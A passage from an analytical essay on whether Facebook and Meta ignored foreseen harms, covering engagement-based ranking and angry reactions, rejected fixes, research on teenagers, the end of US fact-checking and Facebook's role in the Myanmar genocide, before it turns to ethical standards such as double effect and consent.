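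The change also did some good. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan ones had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Both points are fair, but Facebook's staff had made the narrower claim that the new scoring rewarded anger. By 2019 the company had enough evidence of this to meet the first condition.

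### Fixes that staff proposed

Journalists obtained further documents about what staff wanted to do. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced the treatment of emoji reactions. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, covered earlier proposals from 2017 and 2018. The fate of the main ones varied:

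| Proposed fix | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Reduce the reach of posts that hyperactive users favour | Adopted it, but at a fifth of the proposed strength |
| Build a system to identify hyperpolarised content | Rejected it |
| Push down posts that draw disproportionate anger | Adopted it in April 2019, with unclear effect |
| Give angry reactions less weight, or none | Declined twice in 2019, then cut the weight to zero in September 2020 |
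| Stop boosting posts that long chains of users are likely to reshare | Adopted it for civic and health posts in spring 2020, but declined to extend it to most others |
| Stop counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes | Adopted it in 2020 |

Facebook's response to a proposal about chains of reshares is the clearest case of it ignoring a harm. Its algorithm scored a post higher if people further down the chain were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests on civic and health posts, reducing this boost reduced the spread of false content. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, asked Zuckerberg to apply the reduction more widely. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the score that the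 2018 change had introduced.

By Stepanov's account, all three conditions hold. Staff had evidence, they had a remedy that worked on some topics, and Zuckerberg's stated concern was the loss of engagement. This is only her side of the conversation, and he did not rule out the fix entirely. But if staff were right that angry arguments inflated MSI, it was a mistake to judge the fix by its effect on that score. Any fix that reduced those arguments would lower the score, even if people had just as many worthwhile conversations as before. By August 2021 Facebook was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had concluded that the downsides of relying on engagement for such topics outweighed the benefits.

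Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. A proposal that July would have cut the weight of the "angry", "wow" and "haha" reactions. Facebook dropped it at the last minute, which a staff member attributed to caution about treating different emotions differently. Other employees had pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may need it. The third condition holds because these reasons are not doubts about the evidence, but they are more respectable than wanting more clicks.

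When Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Nobody could have been sure of this result in July 2019, but the company could have run the test then, fourteen months earlier.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the attention to anger was misleading, because "love" carried the same weight and people used it 25 to 30 times as often. Merrill and Oremus report that users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from these three buttons. This is a good reason not to blame the emoji for Facebook's general mood. But the emoji's effect was concentrated on harmful posts, and angry comments, at 30 points each,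 may have mattered much more.

In March 2021, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, defended the company's ranking in *You and the Algorithm* (Clegg, 2021). He rejected the idea that users are powerless victims of algorithms. In the full essay, which SmartCompany republished, he argued that Facebook's systems "are not designed to reward provocative content". He wrote that the 2018 change had reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. He also argued, as Zuckerberg did that year, that advertisers do not want to appear beside hateful posts. He listed kinds of content that Facebook pushed down the feed, including clickbait and sensational health claims.

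The lost hours are evidence that Facebook gave something up, although it gained comments and daily users. Clegg's claim about design was also more accurate in 2021 than it would have been a year earlier, when an angry reaction still earned a post extra points. The penalties he cited did not always work. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even when their scores were halved.

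### Extremist groups and Common Ground

Facebook had earlier evidence that its recommendations could do harm. In a 2016 presentation, Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. She wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Some of the people who joined through recommendations would have found the groups by themselves, but even if half would have, the tools would still account for almost a third of all joins.

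Facebook would not tell Horwitz and Seetharaman how it had responded to Lee's findings. Zuckerberg said in February 2020 that the company tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarising. In his essay a year later, Clegg wrote that Facebook had stopped recommending civic and political groups to American users and was extending this worldwide. The remedy was evidently workable, but Facebook took more than four years to adopt it. The published documents don't show that anyone refused it in 2016, or why, so the third condition remains unproven in this case.

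During 2017 and 2018 a task force called Common Ground looked for ways to reduce hostility on Facebook. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, championed it. The team concentrated on discouraging people from vilifying their opponents, and decided not to try to change their beliefs or stop them from disagreeing. It suggested, for example, that if two members of a parenting group fought about vaccination, the moderators could move the argument into a temporary subgroup. It also suggested recommending a wider range of groups. The team warned that some of its ideas were "antigrowth" and would require Facebook to "take a moral stance".

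A team under Carlos Gomez Uribe that worked on news feed quality made a related proposal, Sparing Sharing, to reduce the spread of posts favoured mainly by the most active accounts. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence on the algorithm than someone who did so with 15, and the most active accounts were also much more partisan. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared a great deal to sell cookies, according to people familiar with his comments. Kaplan later said he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings.

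Zuckerberg approved Sparing Sharing but cut its weighting by 80 per cent. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked staff not to bring him something like that again. In September 2018 managers told the news feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value", and Common Ground later disbanded.

Kaplan objected on grounds of fairness but did not dispute that hyperactive users distorted the feed. Another concern was that several proposals would affect conservatives more than liberals, at a time when conservatives were accusing Facebook of bias. Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the review process, thought it reasonable to check that engineers' politics did not influence the service. Facebook could have addressed some of these concerns by exempting harmless groups or measuring which publishers would lose readers. Sparing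 Sharing therefore partly meets the three conditions, since Zuckerberg accepted the remedy but gave up most of its effect for reasons other than doubt about the problem.

Guy Rosen, Facebook's executive in charge of integrity, replied the next day in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). He accused the journalists of using a couple of rejected projects to suggest that the company did not care. He wrote that its research had informed dozens of other changes, some at the expense of revenue. He said that more than 35,000 people now worked on safety and security, that more than 60 fact-checking partners covered over 50 languages, and that Facebook's systems found almost 90 per cent of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. Clegg later told Chatham House that around 40,000 people were working on safety and integrity.

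These efforts make it hard to argue that Facebook did nothing, but the number of staff cannot show whether executives were right to weaken a particular fix. Rosen's figure on hate speech covers only what Facebook removed. If users wrote 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removed 100, of which its systems found 90, the figure would be 90 per cent even though 900 posts remained.

The first measure on Rosen's list was the 2018 ranking change, which he presented as a way to reduce divisive news. A month earlier, Stepanov had asked Zuckerberg to correct part of it because of false and divisive content. Rosen's claim could still be literally true. If the change cut the news in someone's feed from 100 stories to 60, and the divisive ones from 20 to 18, she would see fewer divisive stories, but they would make up a larger share of her news. But Rosen did not mention what the company's own staff had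 found.

### The Haugen documents

Most of the documents about the ranking change became public through Frances Haugen in autumn 2021. Her disclosures also included research on teenagers. In one survey of 2,503 Instagram users, one in five teenagers said the app made them feel worse about themselves. Of those who had felt unattractive, 41 per cent said the feeling had started on Instagram. These answers are evidence of distress that deserves attention, but teenagers can be wrong about its cause, and the survey had no comparison group of people who did not use Instagram.

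Facebook tried some remedies. According to the Shorenstein Center at Harvard, it introduced Project Daisy in November 2019, which made like counts less visible to relieve the anxiety they caused teenagers. The centre identified 70 distinct recommendations in the Haugen studies it examined. Testing one remedy does not show whether Facebook ignored the harm to teenagers, because that depends on what happened to each recommendation.

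Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, called it "just plain false" that Facebook systematically and wilfully ignored inconvenient research. He objected that the newspaper had picked quotations from individual documents and made difficult questions seem to have one right answer. He argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than good, so rejecting one does not prove indifference.

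His objection has some force, because Haugen chose which documents to copy and journalists chose which to quote, so readers are likely to have seen more refusals than a fair sample would contain. The documents support the charge that Facebook sometimes declined remedies in order to protect engagement, but they do not establish the broader charge that it systematically ignored research. Stepanov's memo is the best evidence for the narrower charge, and Clegg did not discuss it. He instead cited a fall of about 50 per cent in vaccine hesitancy among American Facebook users since January 2021, but hesitancy might have fallen as much or more without Facebook.

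Facebook also published annotated copies of some of the research on teenagers, and its researchers resented the annotations. One wrote that the company should acknowledge the real criticism and "stop throwing your researchers under the bus". The message became public in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*, a brief that lawyers for American school districts filed in November 2025.

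### The end of American fact-checking

Rosen and Clegg had both cited independent fact-checking as evidence that Facebook took false claims seriously. When a fact-checker rated a post false, Facebook labelled it and showed it to fewer people. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended the programme in the United States. He said fact-checkers had "been too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. He gave no evidence for this, according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, in which users write and rate short corrections to posts.

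A working paper by researchers at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, suggests that fact-checking under the old programme could reduce the reach of false stories. One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at the news agency AFP for 18 months from December 2021 and collected data on 944 false stories. The team compared the stories that AFP checked on Facebook with similar ones that it did not. Part of the reduction in reach may have come from users' own choices rather than the algorithm. The comparison is imperfect because AFP sometimes left a story unchecked for lack of definitive evidence, and such stories may spread differently.

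The evidence on Community Notes, which replaced fact-checking, is weaker. Indicator reported a resurgence of viral hoaxes in the year after the change, but news events can also increase hoaxes, and counting them does not measure how well Community Notes works. The article's writer helped launch Facebook's fact-checking programme in 2016. For now, there is some evidence that Meta gave up a useful measure, but little evidence that Community Notes works as well.

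Zuckerberg doubted that fact-checking was the right remedy, not that false claims do harm. He may have been right that American fact-checkers had lost the trust of many conservatives, and corrections may not persuade people who distrust them. But Meta kept the programme abroad and renewed many of its contracts there until the end of 2026, often for less money, though it still plans to introduce Community Notes worldwide. The Sciences Po results came out after the decision, so they can't show that Zuckerberg knew what he was giving up.

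### The research Meta stopped

The school districts' most serious allegation was that Meta had found causal evidence of harm and concealed it. In *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), their lawyers described Project Mercury, a month-long deactivation experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Meta designed in late 2019 with the survey company Nielsen. Meta halted the project after a pilot in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

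According to the brief, Meta's internal explanation was that bad press about the company had biased the participants. Some employees were unconvinced, and Clegg asked whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would look like "tobacco companies doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported that, when the allegation became public, Stone said Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller answer on social media, which LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) includes, he wrote that the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome participants' expectations, and that it could not. People who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they left, which in his view showed nothing about Facebook's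 actual effect.

Stone's objection is reasonable, but the large deactivation experiment of 2020 guarded better against such expectations and found an effect in the same direction. The pilot was therefore probably right about the direction, even if it could not measure the effect's size. Eight of the later experiment's 27 authors worked for Meta, according to Reason (2025), so the company did not suppress all research of this kind.

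The plaintiffs also alleged that Meta lied to Congress. In December 2020 it answered only "No" to a question from senators about whether it could determine if greater use of Facebook by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety. The pilot, as the plaintiffs describe it, was not specifically about teenage girls, so the answer may have been literally true. But Meta also had surveys in which teenagers themselves linked their anxiety to Instagram, and it told the senators about none of this research, which they would obviously have wanted to see.

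Another allegation fits the three conditions more closely. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, summarised evidence that Instagram's growth team had considered making teenagers' accounts private by default and had calculated by 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it did. The group says this was the underlying reason Instagram did not make the change then. If so, Meta declined a simple protection to keep its users. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta says that the lawsuits misrepresent its record and that it has made concrete changes to protect teenagers for more than a decade. It has also complained of "cherry-picked quotes" and pointed to the built-in protections in its Teen Accounts. Those protections are relevant to its present conduct but do not explain why it waited.

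In a related case brought by 29 states, the *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes an internal document saying that "our product exploits weaknesses in the human psychology". It also quotes Zuckerberg's deposition, in which he agreed that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. The court, which at that stage had to read the evidence in the states' favour, found genuine disputes about the facts. It did not decide whether the services were addictive or whether Meta had deceived anyone. Meta settled with the state attorneys general two months later.

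Even on the plaintiffs' account, Project Mercury does not meet the three conditions by itself, because Meta stopped a study rather than refusing a remedy. But the case shows that the test misses a company that avoids having evidence of a harm by not looking for it. Clegg wrote in 2021 that it would be "really worrisome" if Facebook did not do such research. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate that company lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage, from its design to the sharing of results. Meta disputes that its lawyers could approve or reject research projects, and says that they never edited results. If Sattizahn is right, missing evidence cannot count in the company's favour, because its lawyers helped to decide what evidence there would be.

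## Myanmar as the severest test

The experiments on polarisation, whose participants were nearly all in the United States, found small changes in how people felt about their political opponents. Critics accuse Facebook of contributing to a genocide in Myanmar against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. The country's authorities had long treated them as foreigners.

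### How Facebook became Myanmar's internet

In 2010 only about 1 per cent of Myanmar's people had phones, according to GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement*. Cheap phones then spread very quickly, and Facebook spread with them. By 2018 it had an estimated 20 million users in a population of 50 million, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Bosworth trusted the number of connections as a true measure of how Facebook was doing, and by that measure Myanmar was a great success.

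Many of these people began using the internet and Facebook at the same time. BSR, a consultancy that Facebook hired to study its effects in the country, wrote in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) that most of the population was still learning how to judge information online and that the country lacked the rule of law. A false story about a murder or a rape was therefore more dangerous there than in a country where readers could easily check it and trusted the police to deal with such crimes.

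### The warnings and the reviewers

People who knew Myanmar warned Facebook of the danger years before 2017. Steve Stecklow of Reuters reported in August 2018 that Aela Callan, a journalist on a fellowship at Stanford University, had met a senior Facebook executive in November 2013 to discuss hate speech and fake pages in Myanmar. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, warned in a talk at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the part radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

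Stecklow also reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. By June 2018, ten months after the worst violence began, the company said it had more than 60, which was still only about one for every 330,000 users.

Reviewers need to know the politics as well as the language. "Bengali" is the ordinary name of a people and a language, but in Myanmar it is also a slur that marks the Rohingya as foreigners, as New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) explains. A reviewer relying on a translation could easily miss the insult, or delete a harmless post that contained the same word. Facebook seems to have deleted harmless posts too. Quartz reported that Rohingya activists complained in 2017 that Facebook was censoring their posts.

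### Hatred on Facebook and the violence of 2017

The propaganda against the Rohingya came from several sources, including the ultranationalist monk Ashin Wirathu and accounts belonging to the government and the army. Robert Huish and Patrick Balazo, researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada, wrote in Quartz that it included racist cartoons, falsified images and staged news reports.

The army also used Facebook covertly. According to a commentary republished by Transcend, the New York Times reported in October 2018 that the army had spent years spreading hate propaganda, false news and inflammatory posts on the platform. Some of its pages appeared to be about entertainment or beauty and had no visible link to the army, so their followers had not chosen to connect with the people running them.

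In August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked police and army posts. The army responded with what it called clearance operations across northern Rakhine State. Its forces killed about 10,000 Rohingya, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. About 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a guide to the International Court of Justice's judgment of 19 November 2026.

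The court hears disputes between states, and The Gambia had brought the case against Myanmar in 2019. The judges ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time the court had found a state guilty of it (ABC News, *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide*, 2026). The six dissenting judges accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations, but thought that an intention to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively could also explain the army's actions.

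The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) treats Facebook as one of the army's tools. It has a section on what the judges called the "Facebook military network", and they wrote that the army "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through this network (quoted in Staschen, 2026). The judges examined hate speech as one of the factors bearing on genocidal intent. But they held, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. The judgment therefore establishes that the army used Facebook to spread hatred on a large scale, but not that the posts caused the killing.

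### What Facebook did afterwards

On 27 August 2018, a year after the operations began, Facebook banned army commander-in-chief Min Aung Hlaing, the army's television network, and dozens of pages and accounts with almost 12 million followers between them, CyberScoop reported. United Nations investigators had published their findings the same day. Facebook removed more pages in October and said it was preserving the data from both rounds for investigators (Facebook, 2018).

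The company also reported progress in finding hate speech. According to a company update quoted by Global Voices, Facebook's systems and staff found about 52 per cent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018 before anyone reported it. Like Rosen's figure of 90 per cent for the whole service, this percentage leaves out whatever Facebook missed. In the third quarter the company took action on about 64,000 items. Still, these measures show that it could do a good deal within a few months once it decided to.

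The improvement may not have lasted. Ashley Kinseth wrote in New Mandala in November 2026 that Facebook was pulling back its already limited moderation while hatred of the Rohingya was growing again, in Myanmar and in the countries where they had taken refuge. In October, attackers threw petrol bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two videos on Facebook appeared to show Rohingya youths challenging Malays to a fight. One of the men shown said somebody had misused his photograph to make them. The Malaysian police believe the videos triggered the attack. That is a more direct link between particular posts and violence than anyone has shown for most of the killing in 2017.

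### What the investigations show about causation

Facebook could have contributed to the violence by hosting hateful posts, recommending them, or failing to remove them. Suppose an army page publishes a false story about a murder, and 200,000 people see it. Only 30,000 of them follow the page, and the ranking algorithm shows the story to the rest. A reviewer who read Burmese would have deleted it after six hours, when 40,000 people had seen it. Not hosting the story would have prevented all the views, not recommending it would have prevented 170,000, and deleting it after six hours would have prevented 160,000. Recommending the story and failing to remove it would therefore each account for most of the audience.

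Facebook's mission is a stronger defence for hosting harmful posts than for recommending them. A service that lets millions of people publish cannot check every post first, but the company's own software selects which posts to promote. The defence is weakest for posts that stay up after someone has reported them.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar mostly criticised Facebook for hosting hatred and failing to remove it. Its August 2018 report called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months (quoted in Euronews, 2018). The mission did not say how much violence had resulted, but wrote that this "must be independently and thoroughly examined" (quoted in Amnesty International, *The Social Atrocity*).

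Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the mission, had gone further in March, when he told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). He explained the phrase, which newspapers have often repeated, by saying that social media had contributed to the level of "acrimony and dissension and conflict" among the public. His explanation concerns public hostility and leaves open whether the army would have acted differently without Facebook.

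BSR carried out its assessment between May and September 2018. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) states that the consultancy kept editorial control. Its method, based on the UN's principles for business and human rights, is designed to identify harms and recommend remedies, not to estimate what would have happened without Facebook.

Alex Warofka, a product policy manager, made the company's best-known admission in the note accompanying the assessment, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018). He wrote that BSR had concluded that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence", and that Facebook agreed it could and should do more. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (Opinio Juris, 2018), a commentary on an international law blog, objected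 that journalists had treated the assessment as a confession, perhaps partly because of Warofka's note, and that its findings gave a different picture.

The admission is still important because Facebook accepted that its precautions had been inadequate during the years when the hatred was spreading. The evidence does not show whether better precautions would have prevented the violence, and Facebook did not accept that they would have.

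Amnesty International made the strongest claim about Facebook's recommendation of content. In the summary of its 2022 report *The social atrocity*, it concluded that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, and had substantially increased the risk of mass violence. In a 2022 press release, it also said that Meta "knew or should have known" this.

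The mechanism Amnesty describes is plausible, given what Facebook's own researchers had found about extremist groups in Germany. Facebook had ranked posts by predicted reactions long before the violence in 2017, so the mechanism does not depend on the 2018 ranking change. But Amnesty's conclusion is a judgement about risk, and it does not estimate how many people took part in attacks, or approved of them, because of something the algorithm showed them. "Should have known" is also a lower standard than "knew", though Callan's and Madden's warnings make it hard for Facebook to claim it did not know.

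### The compensation claims

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in 2021. The first plaintiff, who had fled Myanmar after the army detained her father in 2012, filed a class action, and a second woman later joined her. They argued that Facebook was a defective product whose design rewarded inflammatory content, and that the company had been negligent, according to internetcases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*.

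On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, refused to revive the case, as reported in MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. The three judges ruled that the claims were barred by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs had tried to avoid this immunity by arguing that Myanmar's law should apply. The lower court had dismissed the case on other grounds, and the appeals panel itself questioned Section 230, according to Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*.

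The plaintiffs then asked the full court to rehear the case. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* that Meta was opposing this request in June. Because the panel decided that Meta was immune, it did not have to decide whether Facebook had helped to cause the genocide. A win for Meta on this ground is very little evidence of whether its conduct was acceptable.

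The International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to pay compensation and will set the amount in later proceedings. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has restored to the Rohingya and what it proposes to pay. Amnesty International argues that Meta owes a remedy as well, and in 2022 it drew attention to the lack of schooling in the refugee camps in Bangladesh. The UN put the cost of Rohingya education that year at $70.5 million, of which donors had supplied 1.6 per cent.

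### Why the case is so hard to defend

In the United States, someone who defends Facebook can weigh a small average harm against benefits to the same users. In Myanmar, many of the Rohingya who died got nothing from the service that could offset the harm. More than half of the country's people did not use Facebook in 2018, and the victims included young children. Helping people in Yangon talk to their relatives did not compensate farmers whose villages were burned.

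The missing precaution was also an ordinary one, since a company that sells to the public in a new country normally hires people who speak the language. If a hundred Burmese-speaking reviewers had cost $50,000 a year each, the total would have been $5 million a year, less than Facebook's revenue for an hour and a half in mid-2017. Hiring them would not have disconnected anyone, so the value of connecting Myanmar cannot justify not hiring them.

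Facebook meets the first two of the three conditions for ignoring a harm, since it had evidence of the harm and a workable remedy. Whether it meets the third is less certain, because Stecklow's account shows that the company hired too few people, but not that an executive considered hiring more and refused. Neglect may be a more accurate description, though the company's mission does not excuse neglect either.

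Reviewers might not have recognised that the army was running a beauty page, because finding that out takes investigators. Even with reviewers in place, the army would still have had its television network and its soldiers.

Facebook's defenders can fairly say that the army was responsible. Officers planned the operations and soldiers carried them out, quite possibly just as they would have without Facebook. But the army was not solely to blame. The International Court of Justice also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide because it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined the attacks. Propaganda could have had the most influence on those civilians and on the much larger number of people who approved or looked away. A company that gives an army a large audience and hardly checks what the army publishes bears some responsibility for that influence, though much less than the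 army does.

Defenders can also point out that Facebook carried independent news in a country with a long history of censorship. Shutting the service down would have ended this benefit, but better moderation need not have. Reviewers who understood Burmese politics could have removed more incitement while leaving up more of the posts by Rohingya activists describing what was happening to them.

Finally, hatred of the Rohingya is much older than Facebook. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) recounts the UN mission's description of decades of discrimination and abuse, and there was serious violence in 2012, before most people in Myanmar had a phone. This history is a strong objection to the claim that Facebook created the hatred. It does not help the company much against the charge that it took too few precautions, because past violence against the Rohingya was the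 best reason to expect that people would use a new mass medium against them.

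## Whether a good aim can justify foreseen harm

Bosworth wrote in his 2016 memo that the aim of connecting people justified all of Facebook's growth work. Two years later, Zuckerberg told the Senate that Facebook was an idealistic company that had focused on the good it could do and had not done enough to prevent harm. Both appealed to the same aim but offered different kinds of defence.

### Justification and excuse

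In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of defending an action. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the action but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. In Austin's example, a guest who dropped a tea tray because a row was about to break out has a justification, and one who dropped it because of a wasp has an excuse. Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that philosophers have struggled to agree on exactly what the difference is, but most cases are clear enough.

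Bosworth claimed that Facebook's conduct was justified, whereas Zuckerberg offered an excuse for it. Good intentions can support only an excuse. A doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for allergies may sincerely want to cure her patient, and we may think better of her for it, but her wish does not make the prescription right. To justify the prescription, she would have to give a reason for it that didn't rest on her intentions, such as that the patient was dying and there was no time to check. Similarly, Facebook's wish to connect people is a fact about its leaders, but a justification has to address what the company did, whom it affected and what else it could have done.

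Good intentions have limits even as an excuse. Austin observed that few excuses clear a person completely, and that some, such as thoughtlessness, sound more like accusations. Zuckerberg's plea that Facebook was too optimistic to notice the danger was close to thoughtlessness, and it works best for harm that nobody expected. Foreseen harm is harm that an actor expects from an action but does not aim at, so a company that has foreseen a harm can hardly make this plea.

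To justify a foreseen harm, Facebook needs a standard for judging acts. Philosophers and the United Nations have proposed several, and four are directly relevant to the company.

### Total good against total harm

Consequentialists judge acts by their results. In the simplest version of this view, an act is right if no available alternative would do more good on balance, counting everyone affected. Under this standard, Facebook's mission matters only to the extent that connecting people does them good.

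The answer depends heavily on which alternatives one compares. Clegg argued in 2021 that going back to a time before personalised advertising and algorithmic ranking "would forfeit so many benefits to society". This was a fair reply to critics who hoped that social media would disappear. But Facebook's executives were deciding whether to add particular features, and in what form, not whether Facebook should exist. The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units of well-being, for a feature that recommends groups to users.

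| Option | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Facebook | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facebook without the feature | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Facebook recommending all groups | 1,050 | 235 | 815 |
| Facebook recommending all but political groups | 1,045 | 205 | 840 |

Recommending all groups is 815 units better than having no Facebook and 15 units better than recommending none. But it is 25 units worse than leaving out only the political groups, because including them adds 5 units of benefit and 30 of harm. The other 1,045 units of benefit would exist anyway, so they cannot justify recommending political groups.

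A more basic objection to this standard is that it depends only on totals, not on who gains and who loses. If a billion users each gained a thousandth of a unit, their total gain of a million units would outweigh 10,000 deaths counted at 90 units each. Most people would reject that trade because the dead receive none of the benefit. A consequentialist can reply that companies almost never face such a choice, since they can usually take precautions instead. That is true of most real decisions, but it does not explain what would be wrong with the trade if a company did face it.

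### Double effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In a standard formulation by Joseph Mangan, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

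- The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
- The actor intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The actor has a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

Philosophers often illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bombers. One attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will. According to the doctrine, only the first attack can be permissible.

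A harm can be unjustified even if the actor does not intend it, because it must also be proportionate to the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she aims only to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer, a political philosopher, adds that the actor must be willing to run extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. For Facebook, that would mean giving up some growth or engagement.

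The deaths in Bosworth's memo easily meet the conditions about intention. Nobody at Facebook wanted bullies to find their victims, and such deaths did not help the company connect anyone. Anger is a harder case. If a post draws comments because it makes people angry, and the company wants the comments, the anger looks like part of the means. A defender could answer that Facebook wanted comments of any kind and that the anger merely came with them. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on how to solve it.

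Warren Quinn instead asked whether the actor deliberately involves the victims in something to benefit from their involvement. Facebook does this when a user imports contacts from their phone, because it uses those people's details to suggest connections. Quinn thought such an act was not always wrong, but that it needed a larger benefit to justify it than harm caused as a side effect would.

Critics also doubt that people can decide what an actor intended without first deciding whether the act was wrong. Research by Joshua Knobe suggests that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Two people who agree on the facts might therefore disagree about whether Facebook exploited anger or caused it as a side effect. Walzer's requirement is easier to apply, because outsiders can sometimes check what a company gave up. Zuckerberg accepted a fall in time spent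 on Facebook when he changed the ranking in 2018. By Stepanov's account, two years later he was much less willing to lose engagement to correct that change.

### Consent and fairness

People may have no complaint about a risk if they agreed to it, or if they share fairly in the benefits of the activity that creates it. Writers on self-driving cars ask whether drivers have accepted a risk that pedestrians have not. Facebook's users are somewhat like the drivers, since they benefit from the service and know that strangers on it may be unpleasant. Someone who has never had an account, but whose neighbours read false stories about her community there, is more like a pedestrian.

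Consent also requires that people know what they are agreeing to and can refuse without losing too much. Vague wording on a contact screen keeps them from knowing. Refusing means losing a lot for people like the students who stayed on Instagram mainly because everybody else was there.

In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) gives another reason why consent matters. He argues that platforms govern their users, because they decide what people can do there and settle disputes about what is acceptable. Anyone who governs will sometimes make mistakes that hurt people. Citizens who have authorised a government have a weaker complaint about its honest mistakes, partly because it acts on their behalf. Facebook chose its own mission, and nobody elected it to decide how a society should communicate, so it has less right to ask the public to put up with its errors.

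Applied strictly, this standard would forbid far too much. Roads kill people who never agreed to them, and if everyone had to consent, a single person could veto a road. A more workable version requires that the people at risk get enough from an arrangement that they could reasonably accept it. Pedestrians probably can accept roads, because roads bring them food and ambulances. But this version is vague, since people will disagree about how much benefit is enough.

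### Respect for human rights

John Ruggie, a special representative of the United Nations, wrote in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) that companies should avoid infringing human rights and should address any human rights harm in which they are involved. The commentary on Principle 11 says that companies may also do things that promote rights, but that this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights". A company therefore cannot use its work reuniting refugees with their families to excuse its failure to protect somebody else.

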